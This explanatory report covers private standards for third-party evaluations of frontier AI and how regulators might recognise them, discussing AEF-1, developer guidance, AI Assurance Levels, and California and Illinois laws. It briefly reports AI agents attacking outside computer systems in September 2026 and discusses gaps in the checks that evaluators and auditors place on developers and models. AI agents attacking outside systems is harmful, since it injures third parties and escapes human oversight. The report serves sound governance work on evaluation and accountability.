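# Private standards for frontier AI evaluations and their recognition by regulators

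## What is a private evaluation standard, and what does it mean for a regulator to recognise one?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) counts those whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards prevent it from doing. For example, an evaluation might test whether a system can break into a computer network, or whether it refuses to help a user do so. Developers, the companies that build frontier AI, run many tests themselves and also bring in evaluators, who are outside people or organisations. Some evaluators carry out audits, in which they examine a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria and report a conclusion.

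Evaluators who get access to a developer's non-public information usually get it under a one-off contract. The public rarely sees the terms, and Brundage and colleagues note that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. One possible remedy is a private standard, which is a written set of requirements issued by a body other than a legislature or government agency. On its own, a private standard binds only those who agree to follow it. Recognition is any act by which a public authority gives the standard, or work done under it, official effect. The best-known precedent is the auditing of company accounts, where a private board writes the international standards and many states accept them.

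### Three kinds of standard

People who call for "AI standards" can mean different kinds of documents. A system standard sets what an AI system must achieve, for example that attempts to extract weapons advice succeed no more than a stated percentage of the time. A method standard sets how an evaluator must run and report the test, including the number of attempts, the tools used, the level of access to the model, and what the report must disclose. An evaluator standard sets requirements for the evaluator's competence, security and independence from the developer.

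Older industries make the same split. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a water pipe standard that specifies both the pressure a pipe must withstand and how to test a sample. A separate document from the two main international standards organisations, ISO/IEC 17025, covers the competence of the testing laboratory.

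Private evaluation standards cover methods and evaluators, while regulators who rely on them usually decide for themselves how safe a model has to be. OMB (2016), the White House budget office, told US agencies in its Circular A-119 to prefer private consensus standards to their own, but left it to the agencies to determine the level of acceptable risk. On AI, NTIA (2024), the US agency for telecommunications and information policy, observed in *Role of Standards* that standards bodies hesitate to settle disputes about values, so they tend to write standards that explain how to measure a risk without saying how much of it is too much. A developer can comply with such a standard in full while the risk remains unacceptable, and NTIA concluded that only separate legal requirements can solve this problem.

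OMB expected agencies to give less scrutiny to measurement and testing standards that are "primarily empirical in their formulation" than to less objective ones, which suggests that method standards should be the easiest for a regulator to accept. AI evaluation may not fit that description well, because someone has to decide how hard an evaluator must try to draw a hidden capability out of a model, and that is partly a judgement about which errors are tolerable. For evaluator standards, the difficulty is that OMB's definition of a standard leaves out professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics. A code on evaluators' independence might therefore fall outside the policy that favours private standards, even though OMB's circular treats accreditation separately.

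### Who does what in a mature system

For electrical equipment in American workplaces, a standard-setter writes the safety requirements and test methods. An evaluator, here a private laboratory, tests the equipment. An accreditation body examines the laboratory and formally finds it competent to do that kind of test. The regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), then designates suitable organisations as "Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories".

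In some professions, a person may not work without permission from a licensing body. Accreditation is weaker than licensing, because an organisation without it can often keep working, though it is less convincing. An inspector reviews evaluators' work afterwards to check that they did it properly, as OSHA does when it audits its recognised laboratories. (Carnahan and Phelps use "inspection" to mean examining the product itself.) Finally, courts decide what a standard's words mean when the parties disagree, and whether an injured person can recover money from a company or an evaluator that fell short.

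Someone also has to vouch for the accreditation bodies, but there is largely no higher level of oversight. These bodies attest to their own compliance with another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and some undergo peer assessment.

Frontier AI has evaluators and several would-be standard-setters, but few of the other parties. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still proposing an accreditation programme for auditors, and asking policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. A regulator that recognises a standard for AI evaluation therefore cannot assume, as OSHA can, that others are checking whether anyone follows it.

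### Forms of recognition, from weakest to strongest

The weakest form of recognition is a mention in guidance, where a public body names a standard as useful and does nothing more. NIST does this in the primer by Carnahan and Phelps, which lists ISO 27001 among the commonly used standards for managing information security. The public body gives up almost no discretion and can still reject any work done under the standard, though it might find it awkward to punish a firm for following a document it had praised.

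Acceptance as evidence commits the regulator to more, and American medical devices show how. Under the U.S. Code's *Performance standards* section, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises all or part of a suitable standard, and a manufacturer may then file a declaration that its device conforms. FDA must accept the declaration unless the supporting data fail to show conformity or the standard does not apply to the device. In effect FDA gives up the chance to reargue, device by device, whether the test was a sensible one. It keeps a good deal:

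- It can ask for the underlying data at any time.
- It can recognise part of a standard and leave out the rest.
- It can withdraw recognition by publishing a notice, if it finds the standard no longer appropriate.

Manufacturers may rely on other data instead. FDA states in *Division of Standards and Conformity Assessment* that they may even use a standard it has declined to recognise, but they cannot file a declaration of conformity to it.

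FDA's duty to accept comes close to a presumption of conformity, the legal rule that whoever follows a named standard is taken to have met the law unless someone shows otherwise. In the European Union, this presumption attaches to "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write in support of EU legislation. It takes effect only after the EU publishes the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Companies may still take another route to compliance (European Commission, *Harmonised standards*), but then they have to prove that they comply without the help of the presumption. When a company does follow the standard, the burden of proof moves to the authority, which can still act if it can show a breach or if the standard does not cover the issue. KAN, a German body that works on standards for occupational safety, warns in *Presumption of conformity* that even a listed standard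 may not cover every necessary aspect of a product.

A presumption also applies only in the jurisdiction that grants it. Some manufacturers sell products in Great Britain using the EU's CE marking. Under the British government's guidance, *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025), following a harmonised standard gives them no presumption under the British rules, which reserve it for products that carry the UK's own marking and follow standards designated for Great Britain.

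A liability shield works like a presumption of conformity, but it limits what an injured person can win in court rather than what a regulator can demand. The legislature that grants one is therefore giving up other people's claims. For AI, such protection has so far mostly just been proposed. Brundage and colleagues want narrow safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow established best practices and the safe harbours leave no gap in liability. They also expect a credible audit to help show that a company took reasonable care. This would protect the company much less than a shield, because a court could still decide that the audit was inadequate.

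Incorporation into law makes the private text part of a regulation. Agencies usually do this by reference, which means that the rule cites the standard without reprinting it. Many standards from ASTM International, an American standards body, have entered US regulations this way. The agency no longer writes all of its own rule, but it can refuse the standard at the outset and decide whether to take up later editions. The grounds for refusal are wide under OMB's circular, which let agencies decline a standard as "impractical" if, among other things, it would be ineffective or less useful than another. OMB also asked for a review of incorporated standards every three to five years, or sooner for urgent health and safety reasons or to keep up with technology.

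An agency can incorporate a standard as one of several acceptable ways to comply, which OMB encouraged agencies to consider, or it can make the standard compulsory. OSHA requires its laboratories to comply with ISO/IEC 17025 and a companion standard for certifiers. If a compulsory standard has a flaw, every evaluator will repeat it, and the regulator will have no evaluations done to a different standard for comparison. OSHA guards against this by adding its own requirements and auditing the laboratories.

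These forms can be hard to keep separate. In *James Elliott* (2016), a case about building materials, the EU's Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law, although companies are in principle free to ignore such standards. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected in its *Comments on the Revision of the Blue Guide* (2020) that the standards remain voluntary and that the ruling should apply only to construction products. Whoever is right, a regulator that means to grant only a presumption may later find that a court treats the standard as law.

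### Endorsing a standard, adopting it and trusting a report

A regulator that endorses a standard is judging a document, and one that adopts the standard in law is giving that document legal force over other people. A regulator can do both without learning whether a particular evaluator did a particular piece of work properly.

The American rules for medical devices separate the judgement about a standard from the judgement about the laboratories that test against it. The duty to accept declarations of conformity concerns the standard. Under a different subsection of the U.S. Code, FDA runs a scheme in which accreditation bodies accredit testing laboratories, and it accepts their results unless it finds that certain results should not count. It may audit the results or the laboratories, suspend or withdraw an accreditation, and ask for more information about a device. FDA created the scheme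 to gain confidence in the testing behind manufacturers' declarations, which suggests that recognising the standard had not given it enough.

The same could easily happen with AI. Suppose a regulator endorses a method standard for testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, and writes it into a rule. An evaluator submits a report that follows the standard's format, but the developer gave the evaluator two days with the model and no access to the version without safeguards. The regulator could reject that report and still endorse the standard. It could also trust a report from an evaluator it knows well when no recognised standard exists, though it would have to establish that trust separately with every new evaluator.

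### Why a regulator might rely on private standards, and why it might not

The most obvious attraction of private standards is expertise. OMB wanted agencies to draw on private expertise and save the cost of writing their own standards, and the argument seems stronger for AI than for most products. One commenter told NTIA that only a few individuals and organisations had the expertise to audit cutting-edge models. But having so few experts also makes capture more likely, because those who know enough to write the standard will often have worked for the developers or hope to be paid by them.

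Speed is a less certain benefit. A private body doesn't have to wait for legislation, but the established ones are slow, and NTIA cites roughly three years from proposal to publication for ISO/IEC standards. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that an audit standard fit for ChatGPT in 2022 would have been completely insufficient by the end of 2023. It calls for a standing board that keeps revising its methods, and describes fixed standards as actively harmful. If this is right, the strongest forms of recognition are a poor fit, since incorporation ties the law to one edition until the agency acts again. FDA's approach handles change better because manufacturers can use a new standard as soon as the agency enters it in its database.

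The third attraction is that one private standard can serve several countries. In 2016 Congress told FDA, in a note to the U.S. Code, to consider foreign regulators' experience with a standard when it sets its principles for recognition. A World Trade Organization agreement also obliges members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate. But the agreement does not cover services, as OMB points out, and an evaluation looks more like a service than a product.

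One objection is that citizens cannot easily criticise a rule they have to pay to read. NTIA calculated that buying the ISO/IEC and IEEE standards its commenters cited would cost over $1,700. It also found at least one draft AI standard that outsiders could not read without joining a standards body or going through a national member. Some measures partly address this. ASTM International's website gives everyone free access to read its standards that appear in US regulations. OMB asked agencies to consider whether a standards body would offer free read-only access during public comment, but did not make free access a condition of using the standard.

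Weak accountability is harder to fix. Voters can remove a government and courts can overturn an agency's rule, but a private board answers mainly to its members and funders. A regulator could supervise the board closely, but it would then take on some of the responsibility itself. Bitkom cites a legal opinion that the European Commission's liability increases as it becomes more involved in standards work.

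Industry can also capture the body that sets a standard. NTIA named industry's dominance over other participants as one of three main weaknesses of conventional technical standards in AI. OMB tried to guard against this by defining the kind of private body that agencies should prefer. The body must be open to interested parties and balanced, so that no single interest dominates. It must follow due process, with published procedures and time to review drafts, and it must hear appeals and decide by general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity. These tests are sensible, but they cover how a body works and not what it produces. A committee open to everyone can still be made up of people whose employers pay for them to attend, and OMB itself listed fees among the barriers that keep out small firms and public interest groups. Public-interest oversight, in which people independent of the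 industry and the profession supervise the standard-setter, is meant to address what these tests miss.

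## Which standards for evaluating frontier AI exist, and who wrote them?

Most of the current rules for outside evaluators of frontier AI come from people with a stake in the work: the evaluators, the developers they evaluate, and researchers who hope to build an auditing profession. None of them answers to the kind of public-interest oversight described above. Governments have begun to publish guidance, and the international standards organisations have written AI standards, but these tend to be general or cover something other than testing frontier models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that evaluators still lack a uniform set of rules and have much less power than the companies they assess. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) states that independent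 evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

### The evaluators' own standard

AEF-1, or *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is the document closest to a private standard for these evaluations. Conrad Stosz and colleagues published it in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI systems. Stosz chairs the forum and heads governance at Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, reports that it co-developed the standard as a member of the forum. Evaluators therefore wrote the conditions for their own work, and NPR describes the forum as an industry group.

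AEF-1, unlike accreditation, applies to one evaluation at a time. The same evaluator might meet the standard's conditions one month and miss them the next because a developer gave it less time.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises the standard's minimum access as open-ended querying, which lets the evaluator ask the model any question. Under the standard, the evaluator would ideally also see the model's internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power for exploratory and repeated testing, enough time to be thorough, and autonomy over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

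Most of this depends on the developer. An evaluator can commit to analysing its results honestly, but the developer decides how long it has with the model. According to SecureBio's account of how it follows AEF-1, it asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, so that it can measure what the model could do if someone got around the safeguards. It then discloses which versions it received and states in its public report whether the access was too limited to judge any relevant risk. This disclosure may be the most useful part of the standard for a regulator, because readers can see when a reassuring result came from limited testing.

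AEF-1's independence rules bar the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it, and must state in a checklist whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator can still accept money from a developer. SecureBio asks some for-profit firms to cover its costs, discloses this, and refuses any funding that depends on the results.

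SecureBio lets developers read its reports before publication and point out confidential business information, which it then redacts. Developers may not use redaction to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding, and SecureBio states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Where disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's so that nobody takes its findings out of context. SecureBio lists this last practice as an addition to AEF-1, which suggests that an evaluator could comply with the standard and leave the developer to announce the results.

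The most detailed criticism so far concerns conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, compares AEF-1 with the policies of medical and scientific journals and finds it weaker, although at about 19 pages it is far longer than some of them. His main complaints are:

- The employment question covers only simultaneous work. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal PNAS counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper.
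- The rule on control covers the developer under evaluation but not its competitors, whose stakes the evaluator only has to disclose. American cardiology bodies let a panellist with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.
- Nothing in the checklist would reveal shares held by an evaluator's sister, or an evaluator's fear that a harsh report will cost it access to the next model.

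Some of these gaps have already mattered in practice. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, assessed Anthropic in November 2026 while one of its evaluators was talking to Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman appears to have learned of the job talks from disclosures in METR's report, so METR did tell readers about the conflict, even though the checklist question did not elicit it. He found less disclosure in an earlier METR report that covered OpenAI. That report credited someone who had recently left OpenAI, but the checklist did not mention the person's departure.

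Goodfire, an AI company, is harder to judge. OpenAI named it as an assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not stop the assessment. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. These examples show that a regulator could not treat a clean checklist as proof of independence, though none of them establishes that anyone softened a finding.

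Charitable money raises a similar problem. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Adan and colleagues, in their study of who controls the resources used for evaluations, count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period. They give only partial marks to credits from a technology company. Both positions seem right, because a grant protects the evaluator from pressure by the developer but not from pressure by a donor who owns shares in that developer.

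Nobody inspects compliance with AEF-1. Evaluators fill in their own checklists, and outsiders such as Bak-Coleman can compare the answers with other public information. This check works only on evaluators that publish a good deal about themselves.

### Guidance from the developers

Developers describe outside evaluation differently. In August 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose member firms build frontier AI, published a report on third-party assessment practices among its members. The report starts from the firms' "frontier AI frameworks", the policies in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. Under these frameworks, a developer's staff first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders can support either stage.

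An outside assessor might add expertise that the developer lacks, retest the model with independent methods, or examine how the developer ran its own assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum calls this last task confirmation. Because an assessor doing confirmation works within the developer's framework, it can find that the developer ran a test badly but is less well placed to object that the developer chose the wrong test.

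The report lets the developer decide when to bring in assessors and how deep their work should go, based on what the developer thinks is most likely to produce a meaningful result. This flexibility makes some sense, since a minor update to a model may not justify weeks of outside testing. But a regulator could hardly say that a developer had broken such guidance, because a firm that brought in no assessors could argue that the context was not appropriate.

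OpenAI issued its own guidance in May 2026. Spoiled Lunch's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a short news brief named after the document, describes it as covering how to assess capabilities, safeguards and validity in frontier systems. Spoiled Lunch advised readers to watch whether the playbook changed practice or only policy language. Evaluators assess OpenAI, which sometimes pays them, so it would be awkward for a regulator to recognise the playbook without someone else's review, whatever its technical merits.

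### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues approached the problem from the reader's side. Someone who hears that a developer "passed an audit" needs to know how much the auditor saw, and the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are a scale for telling them. Brundage and colleagues describe four:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
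- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information and requires less trust in the company's statements. The auditor can reach a broader view of risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** takes fewer assumptions for granted and extends the examination across the company's relevant systems and processes. It is not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it in any way that mattered. It is not yet feasible either.

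Brundage and colleagues want every frontier developer to start at AAL-1 and the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AAL-4 would be "treaty-grade", meaning strong enough to support an international agreement. At either of the levels that auditors can reach today, a company could mislead them on something important and they might not be able to tell, which is a problem for regulators.

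At the higher levels, auditors could also examine a model's internals and records of how the company trained it, and interview staff. Some of this is too sensitive to hand over, so a few members of the audit team might read it on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The company's board would receive the full report, a regulator might receive it too, and the public might see a summary.

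The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is stricter than AEF-1 on several points that concern Bak-Coleman. It calls for cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction, and for standard terms of engagement so that companies can't seek out a lenient auditor. Auditors would define their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has picked, and findings would expire automatically once their key assumptions no longer held. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that a finding should apply only to a defined version and use of a system, so an evaluation of one version of a language model would need review when the developer deployed an update.

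None of the listed authors gave a frontier developer as their affiliation, though several worked for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. The corresponding author, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI and now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). In *The Launch of AVERI*, he calls it a nonprofit think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. According to The Decoder, its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which also had staff among the authors, and employees of leading AI companies. Brundage told Fortune (2026) that companies were working out the norms on their own and that no one forced them to use outside experts.

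AVERI is working on audit standards, but the levels are still a research proposal. If an auditor labels its work AAL-2, no body is responsible for checking that claim.

### Public bodies and formal standards organisations

The governments' main contribution is the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. UK AISI (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute, announced the document in July as the network's first best-practice guidance and said such guidance is meant to support third-party evaluators.

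This document is the first discussed here that both deals with frontier models and was written by public institutions. It covers only automated evaluations of AI models, not tests by human experts or examinations of how a company manages risk. It is also guidance, which evaluators may ignore without consequence.

The ten parties named on the guidance may not have contributed equally to it. Adan and colleagues examined the network's three published joint testing exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model. Work on the guidance may have been divided differently. Still, a regulator in a country like Kenya might reasonably ask who set the guidance's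 terms before relying on it.

Individual governments have addressed parts of the problem. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to document their methods and the configuration they tested, report uncertainty and limitations, and withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. The European Commission's AI Office held a workshop on who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator of the riskiest general-purpose models, and published the results as *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

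In the United States, NIST is trying to speed up formal standards by writing "zero drafts", early texts that it then passes to private standards bodies. One of these covers AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST proposed a high-level framework without specific prescriptions in its outline because methods were changing quickly. It did not expect to maintain the text after handing it over, or to have more influence over the final standard than a typical contributor to a national body within ISO/IEC.

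NIST's outline covers AI in general. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST to add an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI, and cited the Forum's own technical reports, including the one on third-party assessments. This is an ordinary use of a consultation, and the developers know a lot about testing these models. But through comments like these, a description of what developers already do could end up in an international standard. To argue for something stricter, evaluators and public interest groups would need to be in the same committees, and they may not have the money (see the discussion of capture above).

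The published ISO/IEC standards have the strongest arrangements for checking compliance but the weakest connection to frontier models. National standards bodies comment and vote on the drafts. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and risk procedures of any organisation that develops or uses AI. ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the firms that audit and certify those systems, and an accreditation body can assess these firms. But a developer could earn a certificate without any outsider testing whether its model can help attack a power grid. TS 104 008, from the European standards body ETSI, also covers AI systems in general. It specifies how to assess conformity through continuous auditing.

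### The September 2026 letter

In September 2026, after a series of attacks by AI agents on outside computer systems, the heads of several leading developers called for "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Evaluators and researchers replied on 18 September with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Early copies listed more than 100 signatories. By October it had more than 200, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

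The letter asks all frontier developers to embed evaluators on these conditions:

- No frontier developer owns or governs the evaluator, or has other significant commercial business with it. Payment never depends on the findings, and the evaluator keeps full editorial control.
- Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the company's board and publish their findings and evidence. The company gets a time-limited chance to redact, and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
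- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators over unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

The first condition closes one of the gaps in AEF-1 by ruling out ownership or governance by any frontier developer, including a competitor. It would probably still allow a minority investment like Anthropic's in Goodfire. The letter has nothing specific on recent employment or job offers, which matter more when evaluators spend months working beside people who might hire them.

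Kalkar and colleagues object to the emphasis on embedded evaluation. They think it encourages evaluation on the companies' terms and for their purposes, and they report that disputes over publishing findings had already begun. The letter's signatories partly anticipate this objection by describing embedded evaluation as a complement to wider access for independent researchers. A harder problem is that the letter's conditions depend on the companies agreeing to them. The signatories want such conditions to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", and offer AEF-1 as one example, but they don't say who should enforce them.

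The letter, AEF-1 and the Assurance Levels also share contributors, so it would be a mistake to count them as three separate endorsements of the same ideas. Stosz led the drafting of AEF-1, co-wrote the paper on the levels and signed the letter, which Brundage also signed. Some overlap is unavoidable in a field this small, but a regulator looking for broad agreement would want to hear from people outside this group.

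### How the documents compare

The developers' guidance, the Assurance Levels and the network's document all address frontier models directly. AEF-1 covers AI evaluations more widely, though METR has used it for frontier systems. The table leaves out the letter because it is a set of demands, not a standard.

| Document | Independence of drafting | Public oversight of the drafter | Precision | Checks on compliance |
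|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | Evaluators wrote it for their own work | None | Specific on control, disclosure and access | Evaluators complete their own checklist |
| Frontier Model Forum report | Developers wrote it | None | Low: developers choose timing and depth | None |
| OpenAI playbook | One developer wrote it | None | Guidance on capabilities, safeguards and validity | None |
| AI Assurance Levels | Researchers and evaluators wrote them | None | Ranks audits by access and confidence | None yet: the authors propose accreditation |
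| Network best-practice document | Government institutes wrote it | Through member governments | Narrow: automated evaluations of models | None |
| NIST zero draft on testing | A public agency starts it, then private bodies take over | Ends largely at the handover | Low: a high-level framework | None at the draft stage |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | Committees of national standards bodies | Varies by country | Detailed on management, not on testing frontier models | Certification, with accreditation of certifiers |

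## What do current laws allow regulators to accept?

The AI laws of California, Illinois and the European Union do not name any standard for evaluating frontier models, so AEF-1 and the other private documents described above have no guaranteed legal effect there. But all three have passed at least one clause that could give such a document official effect. The clauses differ mainly in who decides. In California it is mostly a state agency, in Illinois it will probably be a court, and in the EU it is the European Commission.

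### California's designated evaluators

SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires California's Government Operations Agency to create a scheme for designating AI auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers do not have to hire an IVO. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it.

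When the agency writes the criteria, it must "identify and consider" existing standards. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these can come from government agencies, standards bodies, auditing organisations, AI auditors, developers and independent experts. AEF-1 and the Frontier Model Forum's report would both qualify for consideration, but considering a document commits the agency to very little.

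A later clause sets a stronger requirement: the agency must, as far as practicable, align its criteria with "existing professional and regulatory audit and assurance standards". This may favour the standards that accountants use, because AEF-1 is not backed by an established profession or regulator. The agency could still adopt AEF-1's conditions on access and time, which accounting standards are unlikely to cover. But if the two were incompatible, for example on conflicts of interest, the agency would have a legal reason to prefer the accounting standards.

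The agency could also accept standards for test methods through individual applications. An applicant must list the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies it proposes to use, so the agency might approve methods one evaluator at a time. Two IVOs could then test the same risk in different ways. The agency's procedures must allow for suspending an IVO over "failures to adhere to appropriate standards", but the law leaves the agency to decide which standards are appropriate.

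SB 813 also gives standards some effect in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed "a standard identified under this chapter" is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This clause doesn't mention IVOs, so an audit by an evaluator without that designation could count too. For an organization that writes a private standard, whether the agency identifies that standard might matter more than which evaluators the agency designates.

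It is unclear what counts as identifying a standard. Because the agency must "identify and consider" existing standards, a developer could argue that the agency "identified" a standard even if it considered and then rejected it. The agency could prevent this by publishing a list of the standards it accepts. Even then, the benefit to a developer would be small, because a court could weigh the audit and still find the developer negligent, and it might have admitted the audit as evidence even without the clause.

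The original bill offered developers much more. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have had the Attorney General designate private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certifier had certified a model, a court hearing a claim for injury or property damage would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, unless the claimant showed otherwise. Certifiers would have applied for designation with their own plans for keeping risk acceptable, subject to the Attorney General's minimum requirements, so private bodies would have had a large say in how much risk was acceptable.

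Legislators replaced the certifiers with a proposed state commission, which at one stage would itself have developed standards for AI auditors. The version analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection included assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final law contains neither the commission nor the presumption of reasonable care. The state no longer has to write its own evaluation standard, which leaves more room for a private one, but developers have less reason to follow it.

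The law also affects who helps the agency choose standards. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer, labour and civil society organisations are only among those the agency consults "as appropriate". The agency can invite them to the working groups, and probably should, since developers' employees might otherwise outnumber everyone else in groups that help decide how developers are assessed.

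### California's registry of auditors

AB 1405, signed on the same day, is closer to licensing. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. But an auditor registers mostly by supplying information about its services, any accreditations, and the standards it applies. The agency doesn't have to test the auditor's competence first, and must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

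A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An evaluator that only measures whether a model can break into computer networks might not have to register.

*AB 1405* (2026), as published by CalMatters, requires registered auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards appropriate to the system or model being audited", to the extent that such standards are available. This clause could make a private standard compulsory without any official approving it. If most evaluators came to use AEF-1, an auditor who ignored it might be breaking the law.

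But the law doesn't define "widely recognized", and for some years an auditor could plausibly argue that no appropriate standard exists. The auditor judges first, when it tells the agency which standards it uses. The agency may investigate if it receives a complaint, and a violation is grounds for removing the auditor from the registry or referring it to the Attorney General. The agency can also adopt regulations, which could settle which standards count before a dispute arises.

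The agency has a clearer power over auditors' conduct. Auditors must comply with any additional professional standards the agency adopts on independence, objectivity, integrity, competence or professional conduct. It could use this power to make all or some of AEF-1's independence rules binding.

AB 1405's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than AEF-1's in some respects. An individual may not seek or negotiate for a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit. If METR's assessment of Anthropic had been a covered audit under AB 1405, the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic could not have worked on it. An auditor also may not assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the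 audit, but the final law does not.

The only private standards AB 1405 names as sufficient are those for accountants. The law treats licensed accountants and their firms as meeting its rules on reporting and independence if they follow their professional standards and the report covers the required subjects. Those standards include the code of conduct and the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Attestation standards apply when an accountant reports on a subject or claim that someone else is responsible for.

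This is strong recognition, and it probably depends on the body that licenses the accountants. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its existing powers. Other AI evaluators have no such board, and they must meet the law's own rules directly.

The arrangement has a weakness for frontier AI, because general attestation standards don't explain how to draw out a model's hidden capabilities. Audit teams must also have the necessary specialised expertise, but an accounting firm would satisfy that rule by following its own profession's competence requirements. The Board of Accountancy might not be well placed to judge whether the firm's staff understood frontier models.

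### Illinois requires audits but designates no auditors

California's main law on frontier developers and New York's RAISE Act don't require independent audits. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, identifies SB 315's audit requirement as what sets it apart from both laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this duty to "large frontier developers", companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's requirements on safety frameworks and transparency.

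The audit covers the developer's internal controls and whether the developer wrote its frontier AI framework, followed it and reported what the Act requires. A developer with a weak framework could therefore receive a good audit report, although the auditor may recommend improvements. An auditor could complete much of this work without testing a model.

The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It doesn't specify to whom the auditor must demonstrate this. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers much of the Act, receives a redacted copy of the audit report, but neither it nor the Attorney General has a stated role in approving auditors beforehand.

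Developers will decide which auditors are competent, at least at first. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, another law firm's summary, already advises developers to identify potential auditors before 2028. A developer could choose in good faith and still learn years later that the state disagreed, or it could look for the most lenient firm that might plausibly pass as competent.

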